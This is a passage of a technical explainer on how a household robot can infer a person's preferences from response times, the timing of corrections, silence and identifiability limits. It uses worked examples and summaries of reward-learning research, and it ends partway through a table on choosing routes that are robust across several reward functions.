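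On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the method that used response times reached about 0.998, while the choice-only method levelled off between 0.993 and 0.994. These scores correspond to angles of about 3.6 and 6.5 degrees from the target. The target was estimated from choices alone, so it had no built-in bias towards the timed method, but it is still only an estimate of what these people wanted. The improvement is real but small, and with just two features, the choice-only method had few ways to go wrong.

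Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets for training language models on preferences do not yet include response times, although recording them would take little effort. MultiPref does include them, and its results suggest that researchers would need to time the choice separately, before the annotator fills in any other fields.

### Adapting to a new person from a few answers

A robot trained on many people's preferences might need only a few examples to work out a new owner's. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to do this without retraining for each person. The network takes several of a new person's choices as input and predicts the next one.

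Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can't always recover a person's reward weights from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. The transformer averages the features of the options, counting them as positive or negative according to the choice, and applies one fixed linear transformation. But the average is a curved function of the person's weights, and no single linear transformation can undo the curve for everyone. This limit comes from the simplified transformer, although Sun and colleagues describe it as a fundamental limit of binary choices. Ordinary logistic regression on the same data would recover the weights, given enough choices and sufficiently varied options.

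Using response times removes the curve, because the average choice divided by the average time is proportional to the reward difference, which is linear in the weights. In theory, the same simple transformer can therefore adapt correctly to anyone. In simulations, Sun and colleagues tested this transformer and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on people like those in training and people with unfamiliar preferences.

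| Network | Evidence | Accuracy, familiar preferences | Accuracy, unfamiliar preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | choices | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| One-layer transformer | choices and times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2 | choices | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 | choices and times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

Knowing how long people took to choose helped the network greatly with unfamiliar preferences. It did some harm with familiar ones, because the network could already use what it had learned in training and the times mostly added noise.

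Sun and colleagues then used real choices and response times from 42 people in an earlier food experiment. Each question offered two pairs of foods, and the person received one food at random from the pair they chose. They held back a small group of participants to serve as the new people. With 16 example answers, GPT-2 predicted these participants' choices correctly 63.1 per cent of the time from choices alone and 70.5 per cent when it also had response times. With only four examples, the figures were 58.1 and 60.5 per cent. The questions were short, covered familiar things and had nothing else to fill in, so the response times reflected little besides the decision, unlike in MultiPref.

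The theory also requires averages over many people who share the same preferences, because dividing a single choice by a single time exaggerates the preference on average, since a very short time makes the ratio very large. Ana's robot can observe only Ana. It could ask her the same question repeatedly, but by the third time she would be remembering her answer instead of weighing up the routes, so she would answer quickly however little she cared.

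## What it means when a person steps in, speaks up or stays silent

When the robot asks Ana a question, it knows when she started thinking about the answer. When it works without asking, she decides whether and when to interrupt. If she stops the robot just as it reaches the carpet, the timing is a clue to her reason. Letting it cross may also be a clue, provided she was looking.

### The moment of a correction in Bayes' rule

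To learn from the moment of a correction, the robot needs the probability that Ana would step in just then under each goal she might have. Let hₜ(g) be the probability that she steps in on stretch t of the route if her goal is g and she has let every earlier stretch pass. Then

P(steps in at t | g) = hₜ(g) × Π (1 − hₛ(g))

where the product runs over the earlier stretches s. Multiplying by the prior and rescaling gives the posterior. The product is there because each stretch that she let pass is evidence as well.

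Suppose the robot tries a new route with four stretches: the kitchen, the carpet, a corridor and the child's door. Ana has only a stop button, so she can't show the robot which way she would prefer. On any stretch she presses the button with probability 0.05 for an unrelated reason. The probability rises to 0.6 on the carpet if she is careful, and to 0.6 at the child's door if she is quiet. The robot starts by assigning probability 1/3 to each of her three possible utility functions.

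| What Ana does | fast | careful | quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops the robot on the carpet | 0.071 | 0.857 | 0.071 |
| stops it in the corridor | 0.413 | 0.174 | 0.413 |
| stops it at the child's door | 0.075 | 0.031 | 0.894 |
| never stops it | 0.543 | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| stops it at a time the robot didn't record | 0.124 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

The robot needs to know when the person pressed the button to tell whether she wants it to be careful or quiet. One press is then nearly enough to settle the question, unless she presses it in the corridor, where none of the candidate preferences gives her a special reason to.

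### Predicting when people will correct a robot arm

The probabilities in this example are invented, but Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, estimated such probabilities from 3,585 real corrections. Each of 120 people supervised a robot arm for an hour while it made 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Some of the planned movements led to the wrong hole or slightly off target, and people could grab the gripper and guide it at any time. They believed the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them a bonus. In fact, it followed planned paths, and everyone received the full bonus.

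The researchers trained a transformer to predict corrections from seven features of the movement, measured at every step relative to a possible goal:

- how well the gripper's direction matches a smooth, natural path to the goal
- how far its position is from that path
- how directly it is heading for the goal
- how steadily it keeps its direction
- how early an observer could tell where it is going
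- how far it still has to go
- how much the latest step has added to the total distance

The network outputs the probability that the person has stepped in by each moment, and the increase from one moment to the next is the probability that they step in then. It predicted corrections better than a network that had only the last feature, which corresponds to the usual Boltzmann model. No single feature was crucial, and leaving out the remaining distance mostly improved the predictions. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald conclude that people judge the whole movement so far, not just its current state. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it because both networks had access to the whole movement.

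They then used the timing to infer the goal, choosing among points one centimetre apart on a 40-by-60-centimetre area around the board. One model used only the time of the correction. Another used only where the person took hold of the gripper and which way they first moved it. A combined model used both:

P(g | time, position) ∝ P(time | g)^0.8 × P(position | g)^0.2

If the two clues were independent, Bayes' rule would give both terms an exponent of 1. The researchers chose exponents of 0.8 and 0.2 because these gave the lowest error in a trial on corrections from the first 80 per cent of the movement.

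For corrections in the first 90 per cent of the movement, the combined model inferred the goal more accurately than timing or position alone. When the researchers included corrections from the last tenth, it did worse than position alone. People making these late corrections usually took hold of the gripper close to the goal, so position was nearly conclusive, but the model's fixed formula still gave timing four times the weight of position. Timing also added nothing when the model knew where the person had let go, because people mostly let go very near the goal.

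Only about a quarter of the corrections came in the first 90 per cent of the movement, so timing helped with a minority of them. In this task, timing would mainly let the robot start helping before the person finishes the correction. It could matter more in a house, where the robot can often learn less from how a correction ends. If Ana pushes the robot off the new route and into an empty room, the robot can't tell from the room whether she was protecting the carpet or the child's sleep.

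### Whether stepping in is worth the effort

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to step in. Their formula assumes that a person takes over when their own action would be sufficiently better than what they expect from the robot:

P(steps in | s, a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

- a is the action that the person would take in state s, which follows the Boltzmann formula.
- Q(s, a) is the long-run value of that action to the person.
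- E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of the actions a′ that the person expects from the robot. They have to predict these, because they must decide before the robot acts.
- c is the effort of stepping in.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero.

The robot can apply this to Ana as it approaches the carpet. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose she would always choose her best route if she took over.

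| What Ana expects, and the effort c | Steps in if fast | Steps in if careful | Steps in if quiet | Probability of careful if she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the carpet, c = 1 | 0.159 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.086 |
| the carpet, c = 3 | 0.001 | 0.159 | 0.001 | 0.296 |
| the carpet or the hall, equally likely, c = 1 | 0.309 | 0.500 | 0.691 | 0.333 |

If stepping in is easy and Ana can see what is coming, her inaction nearly rules out "careful". If she would have to get up from the sofa, the robot learns little from her inaction. In the last row, she thinks the robot may still turn into the hall, and her inaction does not change the probability of "careful".

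The MILE program jointly learns a policy for the robot and the person's expectations of the robot. It learns from the steps where the person did nothing as well as from those where they took over. On a real arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a tight hole, it reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of three attempts, while the alternatives barely improved.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald object that this work doesn't check whether the formula describes how people decide. Korkmaz and Bıyık did run a small check with ten people, who took over about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The formula predicted their interventions better than a neural network did, and better than always predicting that nobody would step in, but neither is a demanding comparison. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the formula ignores the past, although people may wait to see whether a robot recovers, and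 that it assumes people know what the robot tends to do.

People also step in for reasons unrelated to their preferences. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) reports that people tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through. If Ana steers the robot through a narrow doorway, she may only be showing it how to fit.

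### Behaviour before and after a correction

A correction divides the robot's movement into what the person allowed, what they prevented and what they did instead. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned these parts into comparisons and learned a value function V from them. The probability that the person prefers behaviour x to behaviour y is

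P(x preferred to y) = Φ((V(x) − V(y)) ÷ 0.1)

After a person intervenes, the natural assumption is that their correction is better than the rest of the robot's plan, though not necessarily the best possible behaviour. The program can compare the whole correction with the whole remaining plan, or divide each into 30 points and compare them point by point.

The researchers tried two assumptions about the period before the intervention. One is that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in, so each moment was better than the one after it. The other is that the behaviour improved up to a peak and then got worse, so the program has to estimate when the peak occurred.

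They used the 876 corrections from the first 90 per cent of the movement to test how well the value functions could infer the goal and forecast how many seconds remained before the person would step in. The goal error in the table measures the mismatch between the inferred probabilities and a target centred on the true goal, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Assumption behind the comparisons | Goal error | Forecasting error |
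|---|---|---|
| the correction beats the plan as a whole | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| the correction beats the plan point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| behaviour got steadily worse beforehand | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| behaviour improved, then got worse | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

People's actions after stepping in were a better guide to their goal than what they had watched beforehand, which better predicted when they would step in. A model that combined the point-by-point comparisons with the steady decline did well at both tasks, though not significantly better than the best single assumption at either. It did about as well on people whose corrections it had never seen. It also beat a version of MILE at both tasks (p < 0.001), but the researchers had rebuilt MILE to learn values instead of a policy, so this result doesn't show how the model compares with the original.

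The good results are partly due to information that a household robot wouldn't have. In training, the program adjusted V to make the inferred goal match the true one, which the experimenters knew. A low goal error therefore doesn't show that people's opinion of the robot declined step by step. The forecasts also started from the true goal. They covered only movements that somebody corrected, so they estimate when Ana will step in if she does, but not whether she will.

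### Silence as evidence

Now suppose the robot crosses the carpet with the coffee and nobody objects. Ana would object with probability 0.8 if she is careful and 0.05 otherwise. If she is certainly watching, the probability of silence is 0.2 if she is careful and 0.95 if she isn't, so the probability that she is careful falls from 0.33 to

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.95 + 0.95) = 0.10

But she may be in another room. If she watches with probability w, the probability of silence is 1 − w × P(she objects | she is watching). With w = 0.3, this is 0.76 if she is careful and 0.985 otherwise, and the probability that she is careful falls only to 0.28. The robot also has to lower its probability that she was watching, from 0.3 to 0.23, because she stayed silent during the crossing.

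Whether anyone is watching matters more when the robot repeats an action. Suppose it crosses the carpet ten times without an objection. If it assumes a separate 30 per cent chance of being watched each time, it puts the probability of careful at 0.04. But Ana may be at work whenever the robot makes this trip. If there is a 30 per cent chance that she saw all ten crossings and a 70 per cent chance that she saw none, the probability of careful is still 0.28. If she was out every time, ten silences are no more evidence than one. A robot that wrongly treats the crossings as independent will become nearly certain that Ana doesn't mind wheel marks, and will dirty the carpet while she is out.

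Even when she is certainly watching, silence may mean only that a route is good enough. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, built a program around this reading. It learns a cost for each action in each state, subject to three kinds of constraint:

- An action that the supervisor let pass costs no more than a threshold B.
- An action shortly before a takeover costs more than B.
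- An action that the supervisor takes after stepping in costs less than any alternative in that state.

They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to learn a sharp right turn. The program marked the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. It learned to avoid collisions from 311 steps of human driving. A method that learned only from the human's driving needed 223 steps, but its car weaved, and its steering was about 60 per cent jerkier. The human mostly drove during recoveries, which are jerky by nature, so the only examples of acceptable smooth driving came from the stretches when the human did nothing, which only the first method used.

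In simulation, Spencer and colleagues also varied how readily the supervisor stepped in. A supervisor who was too passive gave the car too little to learn from, while one who was too active prevented mistakes the car could have learned from and had to do more of the driving. In a separate driving game, the car could improve only so far when the supervisor applied different standards to similar-looking situations.

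### When silence means "wrong"

A dog trainer who hands out treats and never scolds expects the dog to learn from a missing treat. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, put this into a formula. The trainer judges each action right or wrong, and makes a mistake with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ₊ if she thinks the action was right, and μ₋ if she thinks it was wrong. Then

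P(silence | right) = (1 − ε) μ₊ + ε μ₋

P(silence | wrong) = ε μ₊ + (1 − ε) μ₋

In their experiments, people used reward and punishment buttons to teach a virtual animal or object which way to run. The researchers classified each training session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the right actions and whether they responded to more than half of the wrong ones. The table shows what silence from a typical trainer of each type would mean, assuming that ε = 0.05 and that the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand.

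| Trainer's habit | μ₊ | μ₋ | Probability that an action met with silence was right | Sessions, volunteers | Sessions, paid online workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 125 | 59 |
| mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 6 | 4 |
| does both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 93 | 446 |

In the remaining 13 sessions, people seldom responded. The researchers had recruited some volunteers from dog-training groups, which helps explain why so many of them relied on rewards.

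In the carpet example, Ana objects to what she dislikes and otherwise says nothing, but only 10 of these 746 sessions followed that pattern. The people in the experiments had agreed to teach and were watching closely, whereas someone who lives with a robot has other things to do and will probably react mainly to its mistakes. Still, the robot shouldn't assume that silence means approval in a training session just because it usually does in daily life.

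A robot can learn what a particular person's silence means. Loftin and colleagues built a program that starts with the situations where explicit rewards and punishments have already shown which action is right, and estimates how often the trainer stays silent after right and wrong actions. It then uses these estimates to interpret silence in other situations. When volunteers trained it, the program learned the complete task in significantly fewer steps than a version that ignored silence.

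The program assumes that a trainer's habits stay the same, which was true of about 85 per cent of sessions in one of the volunteer studies. It can misinterpret a trainer whose habits change. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a trainer may sensibly praise an action less and less as the robot adopts it, to save effort. If Ana spent last week praising the robot for using the hall but has said nothing this week, she may just think the lesson is finished.

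A silent person may also react visibly. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) describes a system that learns how facial reactions relate to rewards. The researchers trained it on recordings of people watching a program perform a task that determined the viewers' pay. The system can then update its estimate of the reward function while someone watches. If Ana winces as the wheels reach the carpet, the robot shouldn't treat her silence afterwards as consent.

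### People are stricter with robots that look competent

The timing of a correction also depends on what the person thinks of the robot. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 60 people supervised the arm in the shape-sorting task. (The two 2026 papers give 120 participants for the same study.) The robot's plan would succeed in 75 per cent of the trials for half of the participants and in 25 per cent for the other half.

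When the arm moved in a way that made its target clear early on, people corrected the competent robot sooner than the incompetent one. The researchers had expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later. People stepped in after 13.6 seconds on average with the competent robot and 14.8 seconds with the incompetent one. They left 16 per cent of the planned path untravelled with the competent robot and 4 per cent with the other. The results were similar when the arm took the most efficient path, but competence made no clear difference to timing when the movement disguised the target.

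Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue might also contribute, since people had three times as many failures to correct with the incompetent robot. The timing analysis treats trials as independent, although each person contributed many, so the p-values are probably too small.

Competence also changed the mistakes people made, and the error rates show how much evidence a correction or a silence provides. The last two columns of this table give the probability of each response when it was appropriate, divided by its probability when it was a mistake.

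| Robot's planned success rate | Failures that people let pass | Successes that people corrected | Silence multiplies the odds that the robot was right by | A correction multiplies the odds that it was wrong by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.8% | 9.8% | 32 | 10 |
| 25% | 11.3% | 2.0% | 9 | 44 |

Silence is therefore stronger evidence when the robot is competent, and a correction is stronger evidence when it isn't. Wang and colleagues give nearly the reverse advice, that a robot should be slower to take silence as approval when it is highly competent. They base this on the share of uncorrected movements that would have failed, which they report as 7.1 per cent for the competent robot and 4.1 per cent for the incompetent one. But the error rates in the same paper imply shares of about 1 per cent and 26 per cent, so the advice is wrong unless those error rates are incorrect.

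As a robot improves over the months, Ana may begin to correct it earlier, and for smaller faults, because she expects more of it. If its timing model still describes how she responded when it was clumsy, the robot will mistake her higher standards for a change in what she wants.

### Why now, and why not earlier?

The same reasoning applies to spoken instructions. Suppose the robot has brought Ana's coffee through the hall for five days while the child was awake, and she saw it each time and said nothing. On the sixth day the child is asleep, and she says, "Not through the hall." She doesn't give a reason, but something has changed since yesterday, and whatever bothers her today evidently didn't bother her enough to mention before.

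Suppose a fast Ana would object to the hall with probability 0.2 on any day, because the carpet is quicker. A careful Ana would object with probability 0.05. A quiet Ana would object with probability 0.05 when the child is awake and 0.8 when the child is asleep.

| When Ana says "Not through the hall" | fast | careful | quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| first day, child asleep | 0.190 | 0.048 | 0.762 |
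| sixth day, child asleep for the first time | 0.091 | 0.053 | 0.856 |
| sixth day, child awake as usual | 0.459 | 0.271 | 0.271 |

The sleeping child explains why Ana gave the instruction now, and accounts for the whole difference between the last two rows. Her five days of silence halve the probability that she is fast, since a fast Ana would have had a reason to complain all along. The robot can also conclude from the middle row that the instruction will probably lapse when the child wakes up. A robot that ignored the timing might avoid the hall for good.

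The inference fails if Ana didn't know which way the robot had been going, or if she was on the phone on all the other mornings and was free only today. Effort matters here, as in MILE, although speaking usually takes less effort than getting up. If she is in the room and could have objected with a word, the robot can infer more from her silence than from her failure to walk over and push it.

None of the experiments on corrections described here measured when people choose to give spoken instructions. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald support the idea that timing reveals a person's judgement by citing psychological research on how quickly people respond and a study of when listeners in a conversation make small sounds of agreement. Both concern reactions to something that has just happened. An instruction can come long after the event that prompted it, so the robot would have to consider many more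 possible causes than it does when someone grabs its arm.

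## Ambiguity that more feedback does not remove

More evidence would resolve much of the robot's uncertainty about Ana. Suppose it can't tell whether she is fast or quiet, and it watches her carry her own coffee while a chair blocks the carpet. At β = 1, a fast Ana takes the hall with probability 0.731 and a quiet Ana with probability 0.269. Each trip through the hall therefore multiplies the odds of fast against quiet by about 2.7, and five trips multiply them by about 148.

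A reward function is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. Sometimes this isn't possible, because two reward functions give every possible observation the same probability. Their likelihoods then cancel in Bayes' rule, and the robot keeps its prior odds between the two however much data it collects.

### Reward functions that produce the same choices

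Choices determine only the product of β and the reward. However many choices the robot sees, it can't tell someone who cares a lot but chooses unreliably from someone who cares less and chooses more reliably. This matters when the robot has to weigh Ana's wishes against her flatmate's, but not when it only has to rank routes for Ana. Response times can help, but only if the robot knows how cautious each person is.

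*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how travellers choose routes, points out that adding a constant to the reward for every step is safe only when the length of the task is fixed. If the carpet takes one step, the hall two and the detour three, adding 2 points per step changes a fast Ana's totals from 3, 2 and 1 to 5, 6 and 7, which reverses her order of preference.

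A less obvious change leaves every choice the same. *Potential-based shaping* replaces the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function that gives a number to each state. Along a route, each state's Φ comes in once when the person enters and goes out again when they leave, so only the values at the two ends remain, and these are the same for every route. Here is a fast Ana's walk through the hall with γ = 1, Φ = 5 in the hall and Φ = 0 elsewhere.

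| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| kitchen to hall | 1 | 6 |
| hall to desk | 1 | −4 |
| whole route | 2 | 2 |

Someone who loves entering the hall and hates leaving it would choose among these routes exactly as Ana does. But suppose a new table in the hall lets the robot put the cup down there and stop, which adds no reward. Under the original rewards, stopping there is worth 1, so the robot still takes the carpet route, which is worth 3. Under the shaped rewards, stopping there is worth 6, so the robot leaves the coffee in the hall.

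According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), shaping is essentially the only ambiguity left if the person follows the Boltzmann formula and the robot knows β, how the person discounts the future and where each action leads. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the rewards of events that never occur under the observed behaviour also remain undetermined. Economists and computer scientists often add a constraint to get a unique answer. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes how such a constraint selects one reward function from the equivalent set, but Ana's own reward function may be a different member of that set. More varied evidence can help. If the robot saw Ana decide whether to stop at the new table, it could tell the two columns apart.

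### One behaviour, many explanations

All of this assumes that the robot knows how Ana turns her goals into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner*, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce the person's policy.

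Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation could teach it nothing. Even then, every reward function R fits the person's behavior, because there is a planner that produces the observed policy whatever R is. The table gives five explanations for Ana's behavior if she always takes the hall. The numbers are her rewards for the carpet, the hall and the detour.

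| What Ana wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| careful (0, 2, 1) | picks the best route |
| the negative of careful (0, −2, −1) | picks the worst route |
| nothing (0, 0, 0) | follows a fixed habit |
| to do whatever she in fact does (0, 1, 0) | picks the highest immediate reward |
| speed (3, 2, 1) | picks the best route, but wrongly believes that something is blocking the carpet |

Asking Ana doesn't settle the matter, because her answer is more behaviour for the robot to interpret. A perverse Ana might say she hates wheel marks because she loves them. Her answer counts as evidence only if the robot assumes that people usually tell the truth about what they want.

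The robot can't protect itself by choosing a cautious route either. Suppose it can't tell whether Ana's reward function is careful or the negative of careful. The carpet falls 2 points short of the best route in the first case, and the hall falls 2 points short in the second. The detour falls 1 point short in both. In general, a policy's shortfall under R and its shortfall under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, so one of them must be at least half that gap. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, without assumptions about the planner, no policy can guarantee a regret of less than half the largest possible.

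### Why simplicity does not pick the true pair

A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the perverse planner or the fixed habit, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward in any fitting pair gives Ana's policy, and this takes only one short extra instruction, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The habit pair is nearly as simple as a fitting pair can be, because it consists of the policy and an instruction to follow it whatever the reward. The negative of a sensible pair is almost as simple as the original, since it adds only two minus signs.

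They also argue that the true pair is more complex than the habit. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of someone's planning would have to include the strength of every such bias. If the robot halves a pair's prior probability for each extra bit of length, a true pair 20 bits longer than the habit starts with about a millionth of the habit's probability.

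This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. If Ana's brain works out her actions from her goals, the shortest program for her behaviour may contain those goals. The true pair would then be about as simple as the habit, but a tie would not be enough to select the true pair. How much complexity the minus signs add also depends on the programming language, and they may add none in a language with a short command for "pick the worst".

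A similar problem arises in physics, where a "law" that just lists everything that happens may be about as simple as the real laws and starting conditions together. Physicists can mostly ignore this because both accounts predict the same events, but a robot can't, because it acts on only the reward function from the pair.

### Which assumptions do the work

People constantly infer one another's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they could not have learned from observation alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. One reply to the theorem is that a robot needs only a few such assumptions, and that they can be modest.

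Suppose the designer gives a probability of 99 per cent to Ana picking good routes and 1 per cent to her picking bad ones, with careful and its negative equally likely beforehand. After a thousand trips through the hall, the robot still gives odds of 99 to 1 for careful with the good planner over negative careful with the perverse one. If these are the only explanations left, the hall has an expected reward of 1.96, the detour 0.98 and the carpet 0, so the robot serves her well. The reply is right in cases like this, but the robot favours careful because of the designer's assumption, not because of the thousand trips.

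*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 result by Skalse and Abate on how much a robot has to assume. When a robot uses the Boltzmann formula for someone who does not follow it, unlimited data will reveal the best policies only if the person takes the best actions most often. That assumption seems reasonable for a task like carrying coffee, but it fails for someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

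This assumption rules out the perverse planner, but not the reward function that gives Ana a point for whatever she does, because that function makes her every action the best one. To rule it out, the robot must also assume that her goals concern a few features of the world, such as speed, carpets and noise, and stay the same across situations. To rule out the fixed habit, it must assume that her goals affect what she does. The three candidates in Ana's table and the Boltzmann formula together include all these assumptions.

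Information about how someone reaches a decision might replace some of the assumptions needed to infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a strong hand against Bob, who is betting confidently. She may call to win money, having judged from the cards that she will probably win, or to flatter Bob by losing to him, having judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but the calculation behind it is different. An observer who could read the calculation could tell which she wants if they knew what each quantity in it represented, but working that out for a human brain is itself a hard problem.

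### Temptation and false beliefs

Designers can also let the robot consider more models of how people plan and infer which one a person uses. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value and a larger k means a more impatient person. Someone who discounts this way can make a plan and then abandon it.

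In their main example, a hungry walker heads for a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop on the way. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later. With invented rewards and k = 1, and with the shop three steps from the start and the café five, the values are:

| | Doughnut shop | Vegetarian café |
|---|---|---|
| rewards on arrival and one step later | 6, then −5 | 1, then 4 |
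| total without discounting | 1 | 5 |
| value seen from the start | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| value seen from the shop's door | 3.50 | 1.33 |

A "naive" walker doesn't foresee the change, sets off for the café and ends up eating a doughnut. A "sophisticated" walker foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A robot that assumes people make only random mistakes would have trouble explaining either walk.

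Evans and colleagues' program jointly infers a person's preferences, beliefs, impatience, type of planning and level of random error. They gave it three walks, of which two ended at a doughnut shop and one took a long way round to a café. The program put the probability that the walker preferred the café at 0.59, whereas a version that left out time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 27 chose the café, which is too close to half to show what most people would say.

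A separate experiment gives better support. When 120 people knew that the walker's beliefs were accurate and had seen earlier evidence that the walker preferred the café, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Without that background, people more often suggested a different preference or a false belief, for example that the walker who took the long way round wanted noodles and didn't know the noodle shop was closed. The program gave similar explanations, but this test compares them with people's guesses, not with anyone's actual preferences. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard.

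Their program can choose only among the planners its designers listed. If the list leaves out the one the person actually uses, the program still returns an answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that under such a mismatch the inferred reward function is still well defined but may not be the person's own.

### How wrong the model of the person can be

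No model of a person is exact, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging theorem and one encouraging theorem about this. It measures the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its assumed probability, which is 0 when the model is exact.

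The discouraging theorem applies when actions vary continuously, as with a joystick. However small the allowed model error, and whatever data the robot has, a person within that error could have a true reward function very far from the one the robot infers. The squared distance between the two functions would exceed half the largest possible value.

For example, suppose Ana pushes a joystick to 0.37142, and people with one particular goal are a billion times more likely to land within a tiny distance of that value than the robot's model predicts. If that distance is small enough, this hardly changes their overall behaviour, so the model is still almost right. But Ana's push is now overwhelming evidence that she has that goal, and the robot's model doesn't account for it. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the model's error has to match the recorded data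 exactly.

The encouraging theorem excludes such oddities. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises can't become likelier again as it rises further. Then

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

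so a better model gives a better guarantee. The guarantee can be loose, though. If the only unknown is the penalty Ana attaches to crossing the carpet, the curvature under the Boltzmann formula is β² p(1 − p), where p is the probability that she crosses it. For a careful Ana this is 0.082 at β = 1 and 0.0011 at β = 5, and c can't be larger. The multiplier 2/c is therefore at least 24 in the first case and nearly 1,800 in the second. An Ana who almost never crosses the carpet reveals that she dislikes it but not by how much.

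Hong and colleagues' experiments are more reassuring than the bound. In three grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or gave too little weight to later rewards. The error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the error in the model of the person. The results were similar in a game where the player lands a spacecraft and the program infers where the landing pad is.

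Ten people also played the landing game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them. As they moved the robot's model of the players step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the robot inferred the pad's position more and more accurately. However, every model in this test lay on a straight path to the right one, and a real designer's model could be wrong in some other direction. The theorems also assume that a robot with the right model could identify the reward function uniquely from the data, so they don't cover the ambiguity from shaping.

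### Learning from people whose rewards are known

Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without writing a model of the person. The training examples come from tasks with known rewards. One part of the network summarises the behaviour, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any given state. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data the predictions approach the best that the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough, training finds its best settings, the labelled states cover every state, and new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples.

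In a simulation, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it somewhere, but the demonstrations reached towards the goal without picking anything up. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true rewards. Ordinary imitation methods scored 0 or less. In a simpler reaching task, the program could learn even from demonstrations that systematically reached for the wrong place, because it had learned from its training data how the wrong place related to the right one.

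This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the known rewards provide information that behaviour alone can't. The method needs many known rewards. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. When the demonstrations circled a wrong position, cutting the data to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each reduced the pick-and-place score from 0.78 to 0.02. Programs generated all the demonstrations. To use human data, researchers would have to assign people goals, as they do when they measure β, and then assume that Ana pursues her own goals the way those people pursued assigned ones.

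### Choosing when several reward functions still fit

When several reward functions fit the feedback, a robot can also choose an action that does tolerably well under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call these functions the *feasible set*. Most existing methods pick one function from this set more or less arbitrarily and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the output whose largest possible loss across the set is smallest. For planning, the loss is the regret, or how far a route falls short of the best one.

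| Route | Regret if fast | Regret if careful | Regret if quiet | Largest regret |
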